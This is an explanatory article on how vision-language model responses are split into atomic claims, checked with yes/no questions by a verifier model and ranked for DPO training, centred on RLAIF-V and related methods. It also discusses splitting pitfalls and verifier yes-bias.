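# Checking image descriptions claim by claim: how vision-language model responses are split, verified and ranked

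## Why long image descriptions are checked claim by claim

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and describe scenes to blind users. Most have an image encoder, a language model and a module that aligns the two (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023, *FaithScore*). The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, the alignment module converts those vectors into a form the language model can process alongside words, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Much of the literature uses the name "multimodal large language model" for the same thing.

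The answer often includes things that are not in the picture, which researchers call hallucination. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define it as content that the image contradicts or does not support. A description can therefore leave out half the scene and still be free of hallucination, as long as everything in it is right. A statement that may well be true of the world still counts as hallucination if nobody could confirm it from the image. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, use a broader definition that includes both faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the image, and factuality hallucinations, which conflict with established knowledge (for example, mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids). Checking a description against its image mainly tests faithfulness.

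Chen and colleagues trace the errors to noisy training data, poor alignment between image and text, and strong language priors, meaning a tendency to produce words that usually go together. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues point out that developers often crop training images at random to add variety. A crop can remove an object that the caption still mentions, and the model then learns to describe something it cannot see. They also had people correct hallucinations in model responses and sorted the corrections by type. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes 10.0% and actions 5.3%, with the rest miscellaneous.

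Take an invented photograph. Two men stand before a brick wall. The man on the left wears a red jacket and holds a black umbrella, the man on the right wears a grey coat, and three bicycles lean on the wall. A model might describe it in either of these ways:

- Response A: "Two men stand before a brick wall. One wears a red jacket, the other a grey coat. The man in the red jacket is on the left and holds a black umbrella. Three bicycles lean on the wall."
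- Response B: "Two men stand before a brick wall. One wears a red jacket, the other a grey coat. The man in the grey coat is on the left and holds a black umbrella. Four bicycles lean on the wall."

Response A is correct throughout. Response B has three errors: the wrong man holds the umbrella, the wrong man stands on the left, and there is one bicycle too many. But every kind of object mentioned in B is in the picture, and most of its wording matches A's, so a hurried reader could easily miss the errors.

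### What one score for a paragraph leaves out

Marking Response A as better than the other response to the same image and prompt creates a preference pair. Developers use thousands of these pairs to adjust a model after its main training, commonly with DPO, the method Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, and gives more weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It does not need the two steps of older methods, which first trained a separate reward model to predict people's preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it.

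Everything then depends on which response gets the mark. Choosing between A and B is easy because A has no errors, but real pairs are usually less clear-cut. Yu, Yao and colleagues show two descriptions of a clock tower whose clock reads 15:26. One gives the time as 11:50 and gets the colours of the flags wrong. The other gives the time as about 11:20 and puts the flags in the wrong corner of the picture. Annotators usually could not agree on an overall ranking for responses like these, and even a clear ranking would not have shown what the correct time was.

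Long text can mix true and false statements even within a sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured this in biographies written by that year's ChatGPT. A sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A single verdict on such a sentence is too lenient or too harsh, and a single verdict on a whole paragraph is worse. In one of the paper's examples, a reliable source supports two thirds of the facts in one biography and a tenth of those in another, but a rule that fails any text with an error gives both zero. Image descriptions also mix true and false statements, and the responses that people corrected for *RLHF-V* averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or roughly one error every 24 words.

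Those figures come from older models, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Mickus and colleagues collected responses from five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and chose many of the images and questions to provoke errors. In a random sample of the responses, most annotations marked no hallucinations, and few marked more than one. This probably makes an overall score less useful for finding errors, since nearly everything in a flawed response is now correct.

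Their data also show how hard it is to say where an error begins and ends. When one model wrongly answered that a black sheep was grazing with its head down, three annotators all labelled the answer an invention, but one marked four short fragments, another two longer stretches, and the third the entire text. Splitting the answer into statements before judging it at least gives the judges the same units.

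A second problem with a single mark is that it applies to the entire text. DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred response, including its false sentences, and lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including its true ones. The model can learn what the mark reflects only by averaging over many pairs, and it may learn something else instead, such as a preference for certain words. To address this, Yu, Yao and colleagues had people rewrite the faulty segments and gave those segments extra weight in training. Claim-by-claim checking, in the form that RLAIF-V made popular, only makes the ranking more reliable. The verdicts on individual claims are still combined into one comparison, and DPO still trains on two whole responses.

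### From biographies to photographs

Min and colleagues addressed this by breaking each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. They checked every fact against Wikipedia and used the share that was supported as the score. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. The researchers acknowledged that this method assumes there is no dispute about whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the combination meets those conditions reasonably well. Photographs meet them less well, as the sheep example suggests, and the first assumption is weakened most when the method is applied to images.

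Two months earlier, *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had applied a similar idea to text-to-image generation, where the text is given and the picture may be wrong. It used the language model GPT-3 to turn each prompt into questions. For "A photo of three dogs", GPT-3 might write "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" A second language model filtered out questions whose answers did not follow from the prompt. A visual question-answering model then answered the remaining questions from the generated picture, and the score was the share of its answers that matched those expected from the prompt. These scores correlated with human judgments at 0.60, against 0.33 for CLIPScore, an older measure that gives a single number for the similarity between image and text. This is some evidence for asking many small questions, though it comes from a different task.

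*FaithScore*, from November 2023, combined the two ideas for vision-language models. Jing and colleagues used ChatGPT to separate the parts of an answer that describe the image from commentary and background knowledge, then to break those parts into atomic facts about objects, colours, counts and relations. A separate model judged whether the image supported each fact, and the score was again the share that were supported. Most later papers on images use the term "atomic claims" instead, which is better because some of them are false.

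*FaithScore* used such checks only for measurement. Several groups then used them to train models, at about the same time and with help from proprietary systems. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one method that used ChatGPT to split the responses and another that used GPT-4 and GPT-4V, OpenAI's models of 2023, to look for hallucinations in 6,000 image descriptions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues objected to the cost. They also argued that training a weaker model only to copy a stronger one's judgments doesn't show how to produce good judgments when no stronger model is available. Their alternative, posted in May 2024 and presented at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in June 2025, uses only open models. They expected that a model too weak to grade a paragraph might still be able to answer a question such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"

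### The RLAIF-V pipeline

The model being trained, called the policy model, generates several responses to the same image and prompt. A language model called the splitter breaks each response into atomic claims, leaving out opinions. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, which an open vision-language model called the verifier answers from the image. A response starts at 0 and loses one point for each claim where the verifier gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". Two responses with different scores can form a preference pair, and DPO trains the policy model on a sample of those pairs. The updated model then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. The published runs used four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. If the splitter turned each error into one claim and the verifier made no mistakes, Response A would score 0 and Response B would score −3, so A would be preferred.

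Producing the pairs takes most of the computing time. For the smaller of their two models, Yu, Zhang and colleagues spent 48 hours collecting data and 6 hours training on a machine with eight A100 processors.

The same model generates all the responses to a prompt with the same settings, and only the random seed differs, so the two responses in a pair are similar in style and differ mainly in content. To test whether this helps, Yu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the preferred responses with human-corrected ones from the RLHF-V data. The corrected responses were more accurate, but training on them worked much worse. On Object HalBench, a benchmark used to check whether descriptions mention objects absent from the image, 25.7% of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 10.1% after training on the model's own samples. The researchers suspect that the model learned superficial patterns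 from the human texts instead of accuracy.

The two main models were trained with different verifiers. The first, the open model LLaVA 1.5 with 7 billion parameters, learned from checks by the larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5% of responses, below the verifier's own 12.6%. The second, OmniLMM 12B, acted as its own verifier, and its rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. So a model can learn from a verifier no more capable than itself, at least where objects are concerned.

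The results of human evaluation were less encouraging. When people checked 146 responses per model for hallucinations of every kind, the rate fell from 67.1% to 44.5% for the first model and from 52.7% to 35.6% for the second. GPT-4V's rate was 45.9%. The second model did better than GPT-4V on this test but worse on another benchmark, MMHal-Bench, where its hallucination rate was 32.3% against GPT-4V's 28.1%. The two sets of results come from partly different prompts, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, if a model invents objects in a tenth of its descriptions and makes some error in almost half its responses, most of its remaining errors presumably involve attributes, positions, counts and the like.

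### Use in released models

RLAIF-V has since become part of the training of the MiniCPM family, small open models that can run on a phone or a single graphics card. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) describes its use in MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Adding the RLAIF-V stage reduced hallucinations and raised the model's score on OpenCompass, an average over general benchmarks, by 0.6 points. This suggests that a model can become more truthful without becoming less capable.

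*MiniCPM-V 4.5* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same sequence of sampling, splitting, checking and DPO, extended from images to video. The team also used claim-level checks to screen the worked reasoning examples used earlier in the model's training. On MMHal-Bench, the model hallucinated in 19.4% of responses, against 38.2% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a model nine times its size. Yu, Wang and colleagues credit the RLAIF-V stage for this, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the earlier comparison of training with and without that stage is better evidence of what it contributes.

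In 2026 RLAIF-V was used again, as the last step in training MiniCPM-o 4.5, a 9-billion-parameter model that processes video and audio while producing speech. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) reports that the reduction in hallucination carries over from still images to live streams, but gives no figure for this. On MMHal-Bench, the model's hallucination rate was 24.3%, close to the 23.9% of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

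The model card for the next release, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM V 4.6* (May 2026), lists RLAIF-V among the team's projects but does not state that this model was trained with it. All of these models come from the group that invented the method. Tianyu Yu is the first author of *RLHF-V*, *RLAIF-V* and *MiniCPM-V 4.5*.

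## How a response is split into atomic claims

The splitter receives only text, not the photograph, so it cannot identify which parts of a response are wrong. However, the verifier checks only the claims that the splitter produces. If an error does not appear in any of those claims, even a perfect verifier cannot catch it.

### RLAIF-V's splitter

Yu and colleagues split responses partly because the structure of a long text makes its errors harder to spot. The RLAIF-V prompt gives a language model the question and the answer, with instructions to rewrite the facts in them as self-contained sentences, excluding "opinions or subjective statements". The model returns a bulleted list. The prompt is short and has no worked examples.

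The splitter's input includes the question because short answers make little sense without it. If a user asks "What colour is the umbrella?" and the model answers "Black", the answer can't be checked alone, but combined with the question it gives the claim "The umbrella is black." The splitter may also turn the user's assumptions into claims. A question about "the man with the umbrella" could produce the claim that a man has an umbrella, and if no man does, the response loses a point for the user's mistake. This should usually cancel out, because both responses in a preference pair answer the same question.

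The prompt does not define an atomic claim, require one fact per sentence, or tell the model to include every fact. How finely the splitter cuts a response therefore depends mostly on how the model that produced its training data tends to split text. That model is Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues collected about 2,000 examples of splitting from it and about 2,000 of turning claims into questions. They used both sets to train Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model that takes less compute to run on every response. On a machine with eight A100 processors, collecting the examples took 1.2 hours and training took half an hour.

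Yu and colleagues evaluated the rankings and trained models that the whole pipeline produced. Such results don't show whether the splitter dropped an error or the verifier missed it.

### Facts sorted by type

FaithScore splits the answer into sub-sentences at punctuation marks and sets aside those that Jing and colleagues class as analysis. It extracts five types of facts from the rest: entity, relation, colour, count and other attributes. In one worked example in the prompt, "The image features a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it" becomes five facts: there is a couch, there is a cat, a cat is lying on a couch, there is a red couch, and there is a velvet couch.

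Sorting facts into types lets researchers define "atomic" precisely. Jing and colleagues told their human annotators that an entity fact contains one entity, a relation fact breaks down into two entities, and a fact about colour, count or another attribute concerns one kind of entity. Researchers can also score each type separately to see, for example, whether a model does worse on counts than on colours.

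However, the rule for relations can separate details that belong to the same object. "The man in the grey coat holds a black umbrella" involves a man, a coat and an umbrella, but the rule allows only two entities. A splitter can follow the rule by writing "A man wears a grey coat" and "A man holds an umbrella", but then nothing shows that the man in the coat is the one holding the umbrella. This loses the binding, which is the link between a property or role and the particular object that has it. The prompt's own examples are written this way ("A man is in a jacket. A man is in a bow tie."), which does no harm when there is only one man in the picture.

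*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) adapted this method for training and reduced the five types to three: object existence, attribute and relation. ChatGPT receives one sub-sentence at a time with the surrounding text, which it may use only to work out what a pronoun refers to. Attributes now attach to a definite noun ("The couch is red"), but a relation must still be between two objects.

FGAIF has no separate type for counts, and an example in its prompt drops one. The FaithScore and FGAIF prompts both split the sentence "A horse and several cows feed on hay." FaithScore's version lists "There are several cows" under counting. FGAIF's version lists the facts that there is a horse, there are cows, there is hay, and the animals feed on it, but leaves out "several." A splitter that followed FGAIF's example would drop the "four" from "Four bicycles lean on the wall."

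### Identifiers and explicit rules

*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng et al., 2025) deals with binding more directly. It introduces DCScore, a score for captions, and FeedQuill, a related method for collecting training preferences. Both go through a response sentence by sentence and extract "primitive information units", the smallest statements that can stand alone without losing meaning. The DCScore prompt suggests numbering similar objects, so that two cats become cat 1 and cat 2, and giving each attribute the number of the object it belongs to. In a spatial relation, the number goes to the subject. If one claim says that man 2 wears the grey coat and another that man 2 holds the umbrella, the shared number shows that both describe the same man.

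Numbered labels such as "man 2" only help a verifier that receives the whole list of statements. DCScore gives the full list to GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model. FeedQuill has open models judge one statement at a time, so its splitter must write statements that are clear by themselves, with "the man in the grey coat" instead of "man 2".

RLAIF-V's splitter writes statements first and then converts them to questions. Ye and colleagues criticise RLAIF-V for generating question-answer pairs, which they think may leave out important details. Their description of the method is not quite right, but their worry about missing details is reasonable, because the RLAIF-V prompt has no instruction to include every detail, while the DCScore prompt has one in capital letters.

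The most explicit rules are in a September 2026 prompt from *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026), which removes doubtful claims from a response so that the expected share of false ones stays below a chosen limit. GPT-4o-mini split the responses for two of the paper's three tasks, reading invoices and describing fine-grained categories such as bird species. Each claim must be a short sentence that states exactly one fact and has no pronouns. It must follow directly from the response, with no added inferences, and the list must include every distinct fact. The model should leave out evaluations that nobody could verify from the image, such as "a serene backdrop", and remove hedges, so "possibly a dog" becomes "a dog".

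This last rule makes the claim easier to check, but it conflicts with the ban on additions because the claim is now stronger than what the response said. As a result, a model that expresses doubt about a wrong claim gets the same penalty as one that states it confidently.

"Exactly one fact" is also hard to apply. "The man in the grey coat holds the umbrella" could count as one fact, or as two if it also states that there is a man in a grey coat. Two other recent prompts explicitly allow the splitter to keep some details together. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split descriptions written by people, then check which of the resulting claims a model's caption supports or contradicts. They tell the splitter to consider whether separate claims would contradict each other or lose meaning. "White and black dog" stays whole, because otherwise one claim would call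 the dog white and another black. "A red car and a blue truck" can be split, since the colours belong to different objects.

A prompt in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) forbids splitting "inherently linked" facts, such as "red car on the left", and limits each claim to 12 words. "The man in the grey coat holds a black umbrella" fits within that limit, but "The man in the grey coat stands to the left of the man in the red jacket" has 17 words. When both objects in a relation need a description, the limit makes the splitter more likely to drop one of the descriptions.

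### Five tests of a good split

Researchers use different names for the qualities they want in a split, but most of them come down to five:

- **Atomicity:** each claim makes one assertion.
- **Coverage:** the claims together include everything in the response that someone could check.
- **No duplicates:** no two claims make the same assertion.
- **No invented content:** each claim follows from the response, whether or not it is true of the image.
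- **Self-containment:** a reader can understand each claim without the others.

Current splitters rarely invent content. Jing and colleagues had ChatGPT split 100 of their samples and found that 2% of the facts were not in the original answers. One example in their prompt contains an invented fact, "The woman is in a spot", derived from "a Polish gathering spot for women", although the sentence does not mention any particular woman. Newer results on plain text are better. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 responses and found one that misstated its source.

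The same two researchers found 13 claims, or 3.2%, that made no sense without the surrounding text. In FaithScore's human evaluation, answers contained an average of 11.3 atomic facts. If each claim had a 3.2% chance of this problem, independently of the others, about three in ten answers of that length would include at least one such claim.

Image descriptions may well be harder to split. The 15 responses were about people, science and geography, where a splitter can usually replace "she" with a name. People in photographs rarely have names, so a description has to distinguish them by clothes or position. One FaithScore example describes a person on a motorcycle while "others" walk beside the road, and the resulting list contains the claim "There are others." A verifier can't check that claim without knowing that "others" means people other than the motorcyclist.

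People usually check for duplicates by reading the list of claims and marking repetitions. For example, ChatGPT produced "There are two suitcases" twice from the sentence "The two suitcases in the image are black". Hu and colleagues use software to delete claims that are identical except for capitalization and spacing, which would remove this duplicate. It would not remove "Others are walking" when the list also contains "Others are walking alongside the road", as in the motorcycle example.

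Davidsonian Scene Graph, a method that turns text-to-image prompts into questions, reached 96.5% atomicity and 97.5% uniqueness on 30 prompts. Photo descriptions written by a model are usually longer and less orderly than these prompts.

Coverage is harder to measure because someone has to notice what is missing. Annotators can check, sentence by sentence, whether the claims include everything in the response. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes such a comparison of four splitters on 429 sentences of text, in which the annotators did not know which splitter had produced which claims. One splitter seemed to achieve coverage by producing overlapping claims, including many trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Because a splitter can increase coverage by producing more duplicates, it is best to report the two together.

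Coverage can also be measured automatically. *DecMetrics* (2025) merges the claims and estimates the probability that they support the original, using a language-inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. *CREDENCE* (2026) has four requirements, including the simpler condition that every entity in the original sentence must appear in at least one claim. Both were developed for text. For images, OmniHallu reports claim coverage of 0.96.

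Individual splits can be much worse than that average. Atabuzzaman and colleagues show a description of a pizza on a table, split into six claims that come from an earlier dataset, not from their own prompt. The description mentions meat on the pizza, a fork, a knife, two bowls and a bottle. The claims include none of these, so the model could have invented them all without penalty.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In the frameworks that *CREDENCE* uses for comparison, each splitting model had its own prompt, and the differences between prompts created a gap of up to 0.14 in Semantic-F1 scores. *CREDENCE* therefore gives all its models the same prompt, since a comparison of splitters with different prompts may be measuring the prompts instead of the models.

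### Response B, split twice

Response B puts the wrong man on the left of the invented photograph, gives the umbrella to the wrong person and counts one bicycle too many. Here are two ways to split the response into atomic claims.

| Careful split | True? | Loose split | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two men stand before a brick wall. | Yes | Two men stand before a brick wall. | Yes |
| One of the two men wears a red jacket. | Yes | A man wears a red jacket. | Yes |
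| The other man wears a grey coat, not a red jacket. | Yes | A man wears a grey coat. | Yes |
| The man in the grey coat is on the left. | No | One man stands to the left of another. | Yes |
| The man in the grey coat holds a black umbrella. | No | A man holds a black umbrella. | Yes |
| Four bicycles lean on the wall. | No | Bicycles lean against the wall. | Yes |

With a perfect verifier, the careful split gives Response B a score of −3. The loose split produces the same list of claims for both responses, even though they contradict each other on three points, so Response B scores 0, the same as the correct Response A.

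With equal scores, A and B would not become a preference pair, and the model would learn nothing about who holds the umbrella. It could also learn something false. Suppose a third response's only error is calling the grey coat blue. The loose split would still expose that error, so Response B would beat the third response, and DPO would make B's three errors more probable.

The loose split passes most of the tests. Each claim makes one assertion, follows from the response and is clear by itself, and there are no duplicates. The split also meets the *CREDENCE* condition on entities, because the men, the jacket, the coat, the umbrella, the wall and the bicycles all appear. It fails only on coverage, and only if the test compares meaning, because "A man holds a black umbrella" does not imply that the man in the grey coat holds it. An inference model of the kind *DecMetrics* uses should in principle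 detect this, provided it is sensitive to such small differences.

A splitter can produce the loose version while following its instructions. The response says that the man in the grey coat "is on the left and holds a black umbrella". The second half has no subject, so the splitter has to supply one. "The man in the grey coat" and "a man" both make a self-contained sentence, and the RLAIF-V prompt accepts either. A capable model will probably copy the longer phrase in a sentence this simple. It is more likely to write "a man" when the description is several sentences back and the response has called him "he" since then.

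### How fine the claims should be

Even a careful split can be coarser or finer, and this changes the score. Suppose an answer has several errors, and error *j* makes *r<sub>j</sub>* claims false. If the answer has *m* claims altogether and the verifier is perfect, then:

- rejection count = the sum of all *r<sub>j</sub>*
- rejection fraction = the sum of all *r<sub>j</sub>*, divided by *m*

Finer splitting can raise both *m* and *r<sub>j</sub>*. The careful split of Response B has six claims, three of them false, so the rejection fraction is 50%. A FaithScore-style splitter would add a claim that each object exists: the men, the wall, the jacket, the coat, the umbrella and the bicycles. These six claims are all true and mostly easy to verify, so the fraction would drop to 25% even though the response is the same.

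This is a realistic amount of padding. In FaithScore's motorcycle example, eight of the 15 facts state only that something exists.

The rejection count stays at 3 if the verifier is perfect. But a real verifier sometimes rejects true claims, so each extra claim adds another chance of error. If it wrongly rejected 5% of true claims, the six added claims would lower Response B's score by another 0.3 points on average.

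Finer claims also make some errors count more than others. In the example of the red velvet couch with the cat, one of the five FaithScore facts is false if the couch is really blue. If it is really a bench, four are false: that there is a couch, that it is red, that it is velvet, and that a cat is lying on it. Naming the wrong object may be a worse mistake than naming the wrong colour, but nobody chose the four-to-one ratio, which depends on how many details the response happened to give about the couch.

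FGAIF limits this effect by giving each sub-sentence at most one hallucination label per type, however many of its facts are false. The bench therefore counts once as an object error, once as an attribute error and once as a relation error. The same rule can also combine separate mistakes under one label. Response B puts the wrong man on the left and the umbrella in the wrong hands in a single sentence with no internal punctuation, so the two mistakes get one label if both count as relation errors.

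Hu and colleagues instead give a weight of 1 to claims about an object's existence, 1.5 to claims about interactions or spatial relations, and 2 to claims about visual details such as colour or number. This makes the easy claims count for less, although the exact values are a matter of judgment. RLAIF-V counts every claim equally, so how the splitter divides a response directly affects the ranking. Some of these effects cancel out because the same splitter handles both responses in a pair, but not when one response has an invented object with four adjectives and the other has a wrong count.

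The best split is probably the finest one in which each claim still identifies the object it is about. A claim can therefore include a description like "the man in the grey coat", even if a strict reader would count it as a second fact.

### Opinions, inferences and hedges

Most of these prompts leave out opinions, which is sensible because judges do not treat them consistently. In the dataset that Atabuzzaman and colleagues used for general scenes, GPT-4o, which provided the labels, rejected the claim that a photograph of baseball players "captures the camaraderie and teamwork" among them, but accepted that a pizza is in "a cozy and inviting atmosphere". It is hard to see what in the images could justify the difference.

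Unlike opinions, inferences can be plainly wrong, and methods handle them differently. If a response says "The men are waiting for a bus" and the picture gives no sign of a bus stop, the claim meets the usual definition of a hallucination. The RLAIF-V prompt does not mention inferences, so the splitter may keep this claim or drop it. FaithScore's recognizer would probably label it analysis and exclude it from checking. In one of the paper's examples, a response describes a white bird, "which is likely a swan", and FaithScore drops the part about the swan. The *IntroConformal* rule for hedges would presumably turn that part into a firm assertion, "The bird is a swan." The DCScore prompt keeps inferences and marks them as not directly descriptive.

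Nearly half of the sub-sentences in FaithScore's annotated answers were analysis. The share was small when users asked for a detailed description, but analysis made up most of the answers to complex questions, such as why a scene is unusual. For those questions, a checker that verifies only description misses most of what the user wanted to know.

Sorting the two kinds of text also introduces errors. ChatGPT agreed with the annotators' majority label on 90.7% of sub-sentences, and the small open model LLaMA-7B on only 69.8%. ChatGPT therefore puts about one sub-sentence in 11 in the wrong group, and the verifier never checks a hallucination labelled as analysis.

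Leaving out opinions may also reward vagueness. RLAIF-V's score subtracts points only for rejected claims, so a sentence about the pleasant mood of a scene can't lower it, while a sentence about a small object in the background might. Captioning models already tend to become vaguer toward the end of a caption. Hu and colleagues measured how many sentences neither supported nor contradicted any claim from a human description of the same image. Averaged over six models and weighted by claim type, the share rose from 10% in the first quarter of a caption to 28% in the last. Some of these sentences may be correct details that the human writer did not mention, and the study did not test whether RLAIF-V increases their share.

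Ye and colleagues compared DCScore with human ratings of 500 captions, with and without non-descriptive units in the score. The correlation was 0.66 with these units and 0.62 without them. The gain is modest, but captions contain relatively little analysis. It could be larger for questions that ask for an explanation, though the verifier would then also have to judge claims that may not be checkable from the image alone.

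## How each claim becomes a yes/no question and gets a verdict

After splitting a response into claims, RLAIF-V's small language model rewrites each one as a question for the verifier. Under the prompt for this step, which Yu and colleagues print in full, the model must put every sentence in the list into "a general question form" without changing the tense or adding content. For example, "The man in the grey coat holds a black umbrella" becomes the polar (yes/no) question "Does the man in the grey coat hold a black umbrella?"

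The ban on additions matters because the response should lose points only for what it contains. If the converter wrote "Does the man in the grey coat hold a black umbrella in his left hand?", the answer might be "no" only because of the hand, which the response never mentioned. The prompt does not explicitly forbid omissions, which can hide an error here as they can in splitting.

A yes/no question contains the claim being checked, so a "yes" from the verifier always supports the claim. With an open question like "How many bicycles are there?", the pipeline would have to extract the expected answer from the response and compare it with the verifier's. The disadvantage of yes/no questions is that each one suggests the answer "yes".

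### Keeping the "not"

A "yes" answer supports the claim only if the question keeps the claim's meaning. The prompt therefore tells the converter to check that "not", "no" and other negative words are still in the question.

Suppose a response to the invented photograph includes the false claim "The man in the red jacket does not hold an umbrella." If the converter drops the "not", the verifier gets "Does the man in the red jacket hold an umbrella?", correctly answers "yes", and RLAIF-V accepts the false claim. If the converter also drops the "not" from the true claim "The man in the grey coat does not hold an umbrella", the correct answer becomes "no", and the response loses a point for a true claim. A more accurate verifier makes these wrong verdicts more certain, because it is more likely to answer the altered questions correctly.

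Keeping the "not" also causes problems, because negative questions are ambiguous in English. If someone answers "no" to "Does the man in the red jacket not hold an umbrella?", they may mean that he doesn't hold one, which agrees with the claim, or that the claim is wrong. It would be safer to remove the negation on purpose, record the change, and swap the roles of "yes" and "no" for that claim. Image descriptions mostly concern what is present, so the problem probably affects few of their claims. It should be more common in short answers to questions such as "Is anyone wearing a hat?"

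### From two probabilities to one verdict

The verifier receives the image and one question. A single forward pass (one run of the input through the network) gives a probability for every possible next token. RLAIF-V uses only the tokens that would begin a plain answer. The probability of "Yes" or "yes" is *p<sub>yes</sub>*, and the probability of "No" or "no" is *p<sub>no</sub>*. RLAIF-V rejects the claim when *p<sub>no</sub>* is greater than *p<sub>yes</sub>*.

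Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the verifier checks the umbrella claim from Response B and gives "Yes" 0.40, "yes" 0.04, "No" 0.50 and "no" 0.03, with the remaining 0.03 going to other tokens. Then *p<sub>yes</sub>* is 0.44 and *p<sub>no</sub>* is 0.53, so RLAIF-V rejects the claim and Response B loses one point.

The response would lose the same point if *p<sub>no</sub>* were 0.97. The binary verdict discards the size of the gap between the two probabilities, so a near tie counts as much as near certainty. If the umbrella claim had scored 0.49 for "yes" and 0.48 for "no", the response would have lost nothing, although the verifier would have been almost equally unsure.

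The rule also ignores how much probability went to other tokens. If *p<sub>yes</sub>* is 0.03 and *p<sub>no</sub>* is 0.04, the model was probably about to write something other than a plain answer, such as "It is hard to tell", but RLAIF-V still rejects the claim. There is no third verdict for claims the image cannot settle. Under the usual definition of hallucination, these should get a "no" because the image does not support them, but a bare question does not tell the verifier this. One of the prompts in *A Glance Is All You Need* tells the model to reply FALSE if a statement is "wrong, hallucinated, or not visible", and to use no outside knowledge.

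### Stating the claim instead of asking about it

In FeedQuill, Ye and colleagues give the verifier the original statement instead of converting it into a question. They follow it with "Is the statement correct?" and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". This removes most of the trouble with negation, because the "not" stays in the statement and "yes" can only mean that the statement is right. It also removes a step in which a language model could alter the claim.

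Ye and colleagues put the same question to several open vision-language models and combine the answers. This should help when the models make different mistakes, since correct answers can outvote one model's error. It helps much less when the models share a bias. *A Glance Is All You Need* cites a 2025 finding by Jain and colleagues that language-model judges accept about 96% of valid outputs but flag fewer than 25% of invalid ones, and that majority voting does not remove the problem. Those figures describe such judges in general, so they may not hold for short questions about images.

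CapMAS, a captioning pipeline that *A Glance Is All You Need* uses for comparison, keeps more of the information in the probabilities. It gives the model the image and the prompt "True or False?" followed by the claim, then computes a hallucination score from the probabilities of the two possible first tokens:

*h* = −log(max(*p<sub>true</sub>* − *p<sub>false</sub>*, ε))

Here ε is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm's argument positive. CapMAS keeps a claim if *h* is below a threshold. The table applies both rules to the same invented probabilities, using natural logarithms and treating "true" as "yes".

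| Probability of "yes" or "true" | Probability of "no" or "false" | RLAIF-V verdict | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.02 | Accept | 0.05 |
| 0.52 | 0.45 | Accept | 2.66 |
| 0.44 | 0.53 | Reject | −log ε (the maximum) |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | Reject | −log ε (the maximum) |

The score separates confident acceptance from hesitant acceptance, but does not distinguish between claims that lean towards "false". A threshold of *h* = 1 requires *p<sub>true</sub>* to exceed *p<sub>false</sub>* by at least 0.37. The second claim in the table would then fail, although RLAIF-V accepts it. This strictness suits CapMAS because it rewrites the caption without the failed claims, so wrongly rejecting a claim only removes a detail from the caption.

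### Yes-bias

A verifier with a yes-bias answers "yes" more often than the images warrant. Since "yes" always means "accept" in RLAIF-V, this bias leads the verifier to accept false claims.

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measured it in LLaVA-1.5 7B, the 2023 model that served as the smaller policy model in RLAIF-V. They used benchmarks of near-identical pairs, in which a small change to the picture or the text changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". They also used POPE, which only asks whether an object is in the picture. In the four benchmarks below, exactly half of the correct answers are "yes".

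| Benchmark | What the model has to check | Answered "yes" | Accuracy | False statements caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | Captions with the same words in a different order | 95.4% | 53.4% | 8.0% |
| SugarCrepe | Slightly different captions for one image | 92.0% | 57.5% | 15.5% |
| NaturalBench | One caption for slightly different images | 85.7% | 60.2% | 24.6% |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 53.2% | 86.9% | 83.7% |

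The last column is calculated from the published figures. When half of the statements are true and every answer is "yes" or "no", the share of false statements caught equals the accuracy plus 50% minus the share of "yes" answers. The model with 53% accuracy on Winoground catches one in twelve false captions, while guessing would give about the same accuracy but catch half of them.

The same model hardly favours "yes" on POPE's questions about objects, but almost always does when it has to notice who is doing what to whom. This contrast matters most for claim checking. Checking "The man in the grey coat holds a black umbrella" depends on noticing who is doing what, because every object in the claim is in the image. The bias would fit RLAIF-V's results, where invented objects became rare but people still found errors in over a third of the responses. The evidence is only indirect, because RLAIF-V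 used larger verifiers than the model tested here.

Other models share LLaVA's bias. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL also tend to answer "yes" on NaturalBench, even when the correct answer is "no".

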